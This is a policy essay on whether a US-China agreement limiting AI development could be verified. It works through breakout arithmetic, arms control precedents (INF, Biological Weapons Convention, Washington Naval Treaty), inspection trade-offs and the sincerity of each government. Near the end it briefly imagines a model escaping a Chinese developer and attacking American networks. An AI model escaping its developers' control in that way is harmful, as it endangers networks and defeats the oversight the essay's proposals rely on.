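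Sabotage could work faster. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains a paper by Karl Mueller on how states might avert attacks on their AI projects. They could harden or conceal their facilities, threaten to retaliate, or make an attack less attractive by offering rivals transparency and shared technology. A violator could use the same methods against a state trying to enforce an agreement. Mueller's framework also has to account for covert cyberattacks and sabotage, since a victim who doesn't know who attacked can't credibly threaten to retaliate. This makes sabotage a believable response to a violation but a poor public warning, because a government that intends to deny the sabotage can't announce it in advance.

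A state can't easily make a credible threat of open force against a nuclear power. In the same collection, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block all of its missiles, so neither country could safely invade the other. MIRI's draft permits only narrow strikes, but a state that launches one can't be sure its rival will see it as narrow. Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even when they are wrong. A government convinced that its rival was weeks from a decisive advantage might attack even if no such advantage existed. Fear of AI can therefore make a threat of force more credible and a threat to resume development less credible.

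### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the compliant side is eight months ahead when the agreement begins, needs four months to detect a secret project, and needs another two to restart its own work. If the violator advances at the pace developers kept before the agreement, it makes six months of progress in that time, and the compliant side is still two months ahead when it restarts. If the violator advances twice as fast, it makes 12 months of progress and is four months ahead.

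With the old pace counted as 1, the calculation is:

remaining lead = original lead − pace × (time to detect + time to restart)

The lead disappears at a pace of 8/6, or 1.33, so a violator needs to go only a third faster than before.

The reason to consider a doubled pace is METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

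The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. The table applies these figures to the example, with leads measured in months of work at the old pace. A negative number means the violator is ahead.

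| Violator's pace | Progress in six months | Compliant side's remaining lead | Longest detection time that preserves the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 2.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.1 | 6.6 months | 1.4 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.4 | 8.4 months | −0.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 2.0 | 12.0 months | −4.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 2.9 | 17.4 months | −9.4 months | 0.8 months |

At double the old pace, inspectors have two months to find the project instead of six. At four times the old pace they have no time, because the violator would catch up during the two months the compliant side needs to restart. Shortening the restart is therefore as useful as speeding up detection, and it may be easier, since a government could keep research teams together and have its plans ready while observing the cap.

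But METR studied one of the best-equipped developers in the world, and a secret project would have far fewer chips. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so making researchers faster speeds up progress by much less. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's pace of progress would at first have required AI to make its researchers four to nine times faster. The figure is now perhaps ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

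Cotra's simple model treats research labour and experimental compute as equally important, so the rate at which researchers find better methods depends on the square root of the two multiplied together. Suppose a secret project has researchers who work ten times faster thanks to AI, but only a hundredth of the compute that a leading developer has for experiments. Its rate of discovery would be:

√(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.32

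That is about a third of the old pace. With a tenth of the compute, the project would match it. The true figures would be lower because the project would have to run its AI researchers on the same chips as its experiments, but it could also copy methods from other developers, which would raise them.

The pace might also change during the breakout. Cotra points out that sustaining faster progress takes more and more help from AI, so a secret project limited to the models that existed when the agreement began would gradually slow down. If the project produced better models and used them for research, it could speed up instead. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An agreement signed in such a period would need to assume a faster breakout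 than one signed in 2024.

### Eleven years from suspicion to withdrawal

Detecting an arms control violation in four months and responding two months later would be remarkably quick. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, with extensive on-site inspections. The right to inspect expired in 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably in the mid-2000s.

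American intelligence found Russia's banned missile. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) dates the first American concerns to 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. Washington did not announce economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile, or research on an American equivalent, until a year later. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

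Part of the delay came from the way Russia tested the missile. The treaty allowed a long-range test from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia did this, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied violating the treaty, and in January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés what it said was the missile's canister. American officials replied that nobody could judge a missile's range from its canister. An AI developer could similarly split forbidden work into parts that each look lawful, and its government could offer demonstrations that don't show whether the developer complied.

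The United States also had less reason to hurry than it would in the breakout example. James Mattis said in 2017, shortly before he became Secretary of Defense, that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The United States would respond faster to a secret project that might overtake every American developer. But officials would still have to decide how much evidence justified ending the agreement, and if they waited for proof as strong as the 2014 finding, the country could lose its whole lead.

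Washington eventually responded by ending the treaty, which didn't bring Russia back into compliance and also removed the ban Russia had been breaking. The US Department of Defense (2019) called the withdrawal a direct result of Russia's violations, although President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building the kind of missiles it banned. Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* reports that Congress approved $48 million for research on new missiles in the 2019 budget. NATO said it would not deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe or copy what Russia was doing. This was close to Iklé's prediction that the injured side would restore its own freedom to build and do little else.

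Supporters of arms control can fairly say that the treaty eliminated thousands of missiles and that intelligence exposed the cheating. But the case is better evidence that states can detect violations than that violators regret them. It also shows how evidence about intentions can be useful. According to an article setting out the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), senior Russian officials were asking as early as 2004 whether the United States would like both countries to leave the treaty. That was four years before the first reported concerns about the missile.

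### A ban without inspectors

Opponents of an AI agreement often cite a worse case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other members restrained themselves. South Africa and Iraq later turned out to have cheated too. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, uses the convention as one of its examples in arguing that binding limits would hold back whichever country honours them. It advises the United States to talk to China about AI and to pursue crisis channels and voluntary norms, but to sign nothing.

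The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when a ban relies on promises. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification regime and only encourages its members to take confidence-building measures, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet case therefore supports verification at least as much as it counts against agreements, and it is a particularly bad precedent for relying on the other side's sincerity.

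This reply has a limit, because governments later tried to add verification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a decade of work that collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft rules. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador Donald Mahley as saying that the approach used for many other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". If Mahley was right, the convention lacked inspectors partly because they could not have verified compliance.

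AI resembles biology in some ways and missiles in others. The R Street Institute says nobody could distinguish a compliant AI research programme from one that breaks a treaty. That is plausible for small experiments, because a few researchers with a promising algorithm are about as easy to hide as a few biologists with a culture. But the claim is too strong for large training runs at declared sites.

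Even with inspectors, Washington would still have had to work out how to respond. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that Russian cheating was not going to make it rebuild them. A country that gives up a technology as too dangerous can't easily threaten to take it up again. An American government that had come to regard superintelligence as dangerous in anyone's hands would have the same difficulty.

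### Leaving in the open

Verification can show that a state is complying with an agreement, but it can't stop the state from withdrawing later. R Street Institute's other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and Britain 500,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The essay says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's restrictions.

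It blames both treaties' failures on how hard it was to verify compliance and how little a country lost by defecting. But Japan left openly. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios and could not let the treaty continue. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed the American government's regret but accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, dates its withdrawal to late 1936, so the other powers had about two years' warning.

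Leaving an agreement openly is less dangerous than breaking it secretly, if nothing else has changed. In the breakout example, the compliant side would lose no time detecting the breakout and only two months restarting its own work. It would keep a lead of six months if the departing state worked at the old pace, or four months if it worked twice as fast. But if the agreement allowed it, the departing state may have spent years building chip factories and power stations, and inspectors could have truthfully reported perfect compliance throughout. If this had cut the other side's lead to three months by the day of departure, a departing state working at double the old pace would be a month ahead by the time the other side restarted.

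A long notice period would help if the other side used it. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) argues that the United States and Britain did not use the time they had. Japan had accepted the lower ratio in 1922 largely because its leaders knew they could not outbuild American shipyards, but slow American and British rearmament in the 1930s gave its naval leaders a chance to build a rival fleet. After American rearmament sped up, a Japanese government document of September 1941 argued for war soon, because the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. A state that starts to respond but can't finish quickly may give its rival a reason to attack first.

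Knowing Japan's intentions better in 1922 would not have been enough either. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō favoured the treaty because it constrained two stronger powers. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, another senior naval figure, Katō Kanji, was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how opposition to the limits grew among officers until it split the navy in the early 1930s. An American who correctly judged in 1922 that Japan's government meant to keep the treaty would have been wrong by 1934. To see the change coming, Washington had to watch the officers who opposed the treaty as well as the ministers who supported it.

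Katō Tomosaburō's reason for accepting the limits also depended on Japan's weakness. That reason weakened as the Americans and British stopped building and the Japanese navy came to think it could compete. A Chinese government that signed an AI agreement only because it was short of chips could likewise lose its reason to stay once its own factories caught up. A government that feared losing control of AI would still have a reason to stay after catching up, unless its successors stopped believing in the danger.

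## Why a government would agree to be inspected

Inspectors can count chips, tap cables and re-run logged work only after a government has let them in. The argument that verification can replace trust therefore needs its fourth premise, that both states will accept the checks. If a government's willingness to open its data centres depends on what it wants or fears, its motives matter before anyone signs, even if they matter little afterwards. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in arms control generally, the two sides have to be seriously open to making an agreement before asking how to enforce it.

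### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides should usually gain from such a deal. Fear of cheating alone does not explain this, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman state the strong claim about verification more plainly than most writers on AI do: with enough monitoring, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests", meaning ambitions to overturn the existing order. They then ask why states so rarely get enough monitoring.

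Their answer is that inspections reveal more than compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Inspectors must see enough to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. If they see too much, however, the watching state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if the minimum they must see to deter cheating does not exceed the maximum the inspected state can safely reveal.

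In the earlier deterrence model, deterring a government from cheating took at least a 33% chance of detection if it feared its own project would end in ruin, 50% in the starting case, and 83% if it expected a decisive advantage. Suppose China could safely allow inspections that would catch 60% of violations. An agreement would then be possible with either of the first two governments but not with the third. So fear of catastrophe can make an agreement possible by reducing how much inspectors have to see.

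How much inspection a government will accept depends on which state is inspecting. Inspection lets Washington rely less on China's intentions, but Beijing has to rely more on Washington's, because Washington could use what it learned to sabotage a data centre, steal a model or tighten its export controls.

If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, however tempting it was to cheat. Even a slow response to cheating would not matter, since the injured state would have responded just as slowly without an agreement. This may not hold for AI, because a country that has kept to a cap for years may need time to restart development. The model also assumes that each state knows how much the other would gain by cheating. An official who doesn't know this can't tell how much inspection is needed to deter cheating.

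### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. It most closely guarded Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

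Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it.

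Negotiators can sometimes get governments to accept more inspection, as they did with the INF Treaty on land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. The later proposal gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to think that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that these checks might miss some violations.

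### What a data centre would give away

Some features of AI make this trade-off worse. Permitted and forbidden work use the same chips, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in restraining military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of such technology. Other features ease the trade-off. Large data centres are few compared with aircraft factories or army barracks, and private companies own many of them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest at civilian sites that play no part in a country's security.

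The most valuable secret in a data centre is the model itself. Someone who copies its weights has the whole product, which may have taken billions of dollars to develop. America has more to lose from such theft because its models are better. Details of a building's power supply and cooling would also help an attacker. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment sites that international inspectors had visited for years. That could make a government reluctant to admit inspectors, even though it doesn't show that the inspections helped the bombers.

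China would have another reason to hesitate, much like Britain's in the 1930s. An honest list of its chips would show Washington how few China had and which were smuggled. American officials could use the list to prosecute dealers or to aim export controls at the worst shortages. A treaty could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips, but Washington would still know how many chips China had.

Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It is hardest where a treaty has to cover military and intelligence work. They suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, since one military customer could make a whole commercial data centre off limits to inspectors. Methods that check a computation without revealing it would let states accept more inspection, as the missile sensor did. A neutral inspectorate might also help,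 but each state would have to believe the other had not infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt that.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an unscrupulous state learns more from arms control than an honest one does. History gives some support to this worry, which American officials shared in the 1930s and again in the 1980s. But the worry is a reason to limit what inspectors can see, and it applies to American inspectors in China as well.

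### Whether only friends can agree

Rivalry itself may be a simpler reason why rivals seldom accept inspection. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it never can. His "arms control paradox" is that the states most inclined to fight each other are the least interested in limiting their weapons. Bauer summarises the paradox as the view that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. An aphorism of Gray's in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), that arms control "works best when least needed", is milder because it allows that arms control could do some good between enemies.

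Gray's argument has had a revival. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, complains that Americans assume their opponents share their goals. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that hostile states will not limit the capabilities they consider critical to their political aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiations. Dodge and Hochberg apply Gray's case to AI and expect China to join only if its leaders think an agreement will give them an advantage over the United States.

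Hostile states have signed agreements, though, without needing to share goals. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage. The Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Two rivals can both expect an advantage from the same treaty if they value different things or if one of them is mistaken.

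A defender of Gray can reply that these agreements limited only what neither side much wanted. Many American strategists thought missile defences cost more than they were worth, and the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles capped launchers but let both countries keep adding warheads to each missile. The reply is weaker for the INF Treaty, which eliminated thousands of missiles, and for the Washington Naval Treaty, which required navies to scrap battleships still under construction. But the INF Treaty came as relations were improving, and the naval limits collapsed when Japan's aims changed, so neither case refutes the milder version of Gray's claim.

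Coe and Vaynman's cases offer a better test, because some involve the same rivals with different outcomes. The superpowers couldn't agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on a similar idea in 1972, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. The interwar powers limited ships while leaving aircraft unrestricted. Hostility alone can't explain either difference, though it may explain part of the first, since relations between Washington and Moscow had also warmed by 1972. If Gray's supporters treat every agreement as proof that its members weren't really enemies, no evidence could count against their view.

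Domestic politics can matter too. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. If that is right, adversaries who seem unable to reach an agreement under their current leaders may still reach one later.

The defender's reply also suggests how a treaty on AI could succeed. If rivals give up only what they don't much want, a treaty's chances depend on how much they want superintelligence. Leaders who expect to control it will want it badly, but those who expect to lose control of it have less to give up, and the treaty starts to resemble the ones that Gray's defenders dismiss as easy. On this view, whether there will be a treaty to verify depends on how concerned China and the United States are about catastrophic risk.

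### Whether saying yes proves anything

A leader who is unconcerned about losing control of AI can easily give a speech about the danger. Admitting inspectors is harder for any government, and it should be harder still for one that plans to cheat, because the inspectors might catch it. Accepting intrusive checks is therefore some evidence that a government intends to comply. The strength of that evidence depends on how differently honest and dishonest governments would respond to the same offer.

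Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing intends to comply. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how that estimate should change after Beijing accepts or refuses inspections.

| Inspection on offer | Honest governments that accept | Planned cheats that accept | Chance of honesty after a yes | Chance of honesty after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites only | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
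| Declared sites and searches for hidden ones | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Access that could endanger the regime | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

Agreeing to inspections of declared sites is very weak evidence of a government's sincerity, because it can accept them and cheat somewhere else. Accepting searches for hidden sites is much stronger evidence. In the last row, a refusal barely changes the estimate, since almost any government would refuse. American officials made roughly the mistake of treating such a refusal as strong evidence in the case of Iraq.

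A government that plans to cheat might still accept demanding inspections. It might underestimate the inspectors, as North Korea seems to have done in 1992, when the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's plutonium declaration did not match the samples. It might be under pressure, as Iraq was after the Gulf War, when it admitted inspectors but concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. It might also plan to wait until the inspections end. Russia accepted the INF Treaty's inspections until they expired, and developed its banned missile only later.

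Some governments would agree to be inspected because they expect no punishment for violations. Coe and Vaynman report that intrusive supervision of Germany after the First World War worked while it lasted. But Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew about Germany's violations and did nothing to stop them. A government that expected the same treatment could admit inspectors even if it planned to violate the agreement.

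Even the most convincing agreement to be inspected is evidence that a government intends to comply, not that it is concerned about catastrophic risk. A government without that concern might accept inspectors so that it can send its own to AI labs in California. Washington may not mind, as long as the other government still wants that access.

### China's record with inspectors

China has admitted international inspectors for decades, mostly to civilian sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, but all of them have volunteered some facilities. China's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in 1989 and covers civilian facilities that China chooses. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. The agency works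 in China alongside the country's own nuclear regulators. These arrangements do not give inspectors access to China's weapons programme, and the equivalent American agreement also excludes sites important to national security.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more demanding, because members must declare relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors to them. China has belonged to it since it took effect in 1997. China had an additional reason to welcome inspectors, because they also oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none has. Although China accepts routine inspections, the US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations, citing research on toxins and drug-based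 agents.

China was more reluctant to accept inspections over nuclear testing. While negotiating the 1996 test ban treaty, it tried to make on-site inspections harder to trigger and objected to relying on other countries' spying, at which the United States was far better. Under the final text, an inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member council. China signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States, so no country can yet request an inspection. China does host some of the treaty's monitoring stations.

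China has never let American inspectors verify limits on its nuclear arsenal, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan. Its officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, because a country with few weapons relies partly on hiding them. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict that a weak state will object to openness whether or not it means to cheat.

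For AI, the record suggests that Beijing might accept inspections by a multilateral body at commercial data centres, under rules that also bind the United States. It gives little reason to expect that Beijing would let American officials into military ones. It is also weak evidence of whether China intends to comply, since China gave up very little by opening civilian reactors.

### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

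Chinese officials talk about monitoring AI much more readily than about letting foreigners monitor China. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for technological monitoring and early warning. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) used similar language and also mentioned laws and emergency response. Both statements could describe a purely domestic system. None of the official statements that MIRI collected as promising signs offers to admit inspectors.

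The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 goes a little further by proposing shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that the plan was issued by the conference rather than directly by the central government, and that nobody has publicly identified the bodies that would carry it out.

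Chinese scientists have been more specific. In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts, produced a statement in Shanghai that called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", or things that AI systems must never do. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. The Chinese signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and an institute director at a state-affiliated think tank that helps write China's AI standards. They presented the statement to senior Chinese officials.

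This is good evidence that well-connected people in China take verification seriously, but it does not commit the government to anything. The Shanghai statement is also about how AI systems behave, which is harder to check than how much computing a country does. At an earlier meeting in Venice in 2024, the group asked for research on ways to verify the safety claims of states as well as developers. The Venice text, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards. The group's 2026 London statement focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions better testing among its priorities but does not mention inspections between states.

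Concordia AI reports that in May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put reciprocity first among three principles for cooperation. Cai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models.

The governments have agreed to less. Alongside their new dialogue they promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions no inspections. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics fear Beijing will use such talks to complain about export controls. Diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation in the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, though the ChinaFile article acknowledges that China has since become more attentive to AI risks. A useful test of the new dialogue will be whether Beijing sends engineers who can discuss how an inspection would work.

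### When Beijing means it and a province doesn't

Even if Xi intended to keep an agreement, thousands of people would have to carry it out. Beijing has had trouble getting its orders followed before. In the years after it announced a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

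Local officials face similar temptations with AI, because they earn promotion partly through economic growth and a successful AI company brings investment and prestige. They might warn such a company before an inspection or help it explain away missing chips. Regulators enforce China's existing AI rules unevenly, often in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. Concordia AI counted 22 companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025, but found the companies' public accounts of carrying out those commitments too generic to reveal much.

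Small risks add up across many companies. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of breaking the cap in a given year, there would be a 33% chance of at least one violation, even with a perfectly sincere government. Beijing may control AI better than it controlled pollution, because the power and chips needed for large training runs are easier to track than smoke from thousands of factories, but smaller runs would be harder to stop.

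Inspectors who found such a violation might not be able to tell whether Beijing had ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Ending the agreement over one company's cheating could restart a race that neither government wants, so a treaty could give the host government a short period to shut the project down and punish those responsible. Beijing's response would then be evidence of whether it had been involved, though a government that had ordered the violation could also sacrifice a company to protect the programme.

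A government afraid of what its companies might build can search for violations with police powers that no foreign inspector will have, so outside inspection can't fully replace a government's own concern. Such a government might even welcome foreign inspectors as a check on its own provinces.

### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

A Chinese official has at least as much reason to ask whether the Americans are sincere. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi has taken a more measured tone. Vice President Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. If Beijing takes Trump and Vance at their word, it has to ask why a government unconcerned about the risk would limit its own companies.

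American policy supports the same conclusion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal approach that is voluntary and puts adoption first. A June 2026 order lets developers give the government early access to their most powerful models, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Another presidential document from the same week orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A Chinese general could read that as a sign that Washington will not accept limits on military AI from anyone.

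Given American policy on chip exports, someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Americans want safety rules that preserve their lead, just as Dodge and Hochberg conclude that China wants rules that erase it. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) notes that around the time of the May 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, a congressional committee advanced a bill to tighten allied controls on chipmaking machines. It adds that during the meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese companies could use loopholes in export controls to narrow America's lead to a few months. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington offered Beijing the system in September but kept export controls out of the discussion.

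Beijing also has to wonder how long an American promise would last. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It had also rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001. American courts might make companies obey a treaty, but they would not stop a president from withdrawing.

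However, American journalists and employees expose secrets that their Chinese counterparts could not safely publish, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor. Washington can also restrain its companies. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. But this showed only that the government has power over a company, not that it would let Chinese inspectors watch them both.

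These doubts affect how closely Washington would have to inspect China. In the earlier deterrence model, a detection probability of 0.50 was enough to deter a government from cheating if it did not suspect the United States of cheating. The required probability rose to 0.54 if the government saw a 5% chance of American cheating, 0.69 at 25%, and 0.88 at 50%. A Beijing that distrusts Washington also has more to fear from inspectors, so it will accept less inspection just when Washington needs more. If China could safely allow a detection probability of at most 0.6, an agreement would be possible at 5% suspicion but not at 25%.

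The United States could therefore make China's compliance easier to verify by opening its own data centres to inspection. It has far more of them than China does, and some do work for the military and the intelligence agencies. American officials who want inspectors in Chinese data centres will have to decide which of their own to show Chinese engineers.

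## Which agreements depend on sincerity and which do not

Every government in the earlier deterrence table would gain more from an undetected violation than from a working agreement, so it complies only if it fears detection. But governments also make promises they would keep even if nobody were watching. In the model, this happens when a working agreement is worth more to a state than secretly breaking it (V is larger than G), which puts the required detection probability below zero.

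Washington can rely on Beijing's interests, without knowing whether its leaders fear catastrophe, in two kinds of agreement. In the first, each state wants to do what it promised whatever the other does. In the second, each wants to do it only if the other does too, just as a driver keeps to the left because everyone else does. An arms limit is harder, because each side would be best off cheating while the other complied.

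Leaders will be more tempted to break a ban on superintelligence if they expect to control the result. But almost any government would want a working hotline, whether or not it expects to control superintelligence.

The table lists agreements roughly from least to most demanding. It splits human control into two rows because nuclear weapons raise fewer difficulties than other weapons.

| Agreement | What needs checking | Can outsiders check it? | Main reason to comply | Official progress by November 2026 |
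|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Whether each side reports serious incidents | Only partly | Avoiding a dangerous misunderstanding | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Keeping AI from non-state attackers | Developers' security and what they release | Releases yes, security partly | Fear of the same criminals and terrorists | Topic for talks since May 2026 |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Secret command procedures | No | Leaders want to keep the decision | Joint statement in 2024 |
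| Human control over other major military action | Military software and procedures | No | Distrust of the machines | Understanding in November 2026, according to Bessent |
| Shared safety guidelines | Whether developers follow them | Partly | The guidelines are useful | Exchange of practices planned |
| Required tests before release | Whether the tests were thorough and the results honest | Partly | Concern, or access to markets | None |
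| Cap on training | Chip use at declared and hidden sites | Fairly well at declared sites, poorly at hidden ones | Fear of detection | None |
| Halt to work towards superintelligence | Chip use and research | Research very poorly | Concern, as well as fear of detection | None |

### Hotlines and common enemies

The two governments have spent three years on the kinds of agreement near the top of this table. CGAIG traces their talks to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to the Geneva round in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the leaders had agreed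 to a dialogue between their governments.

In September, the two governments named their AI talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says that the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the two countries will set up a channel for incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the name is no evidence that either government has come to fear the kind of system MIRI wants to ban.

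A hotline needs very little verification, since each side can test it by calling the other. Neither side can check that the other reports every serious incident, and a government might keep quiet about one that embarrassed it or exposed weak security at a leading company. But if a model escaped from a Chinese developer and started attacking American networks, Washington might take the attack for an act of war unless Beijing explained what had happened. That gives Beijing a good reason to call, whatever it thinks about human extinction. Real concern about loss of control would mostly affect how early it called.

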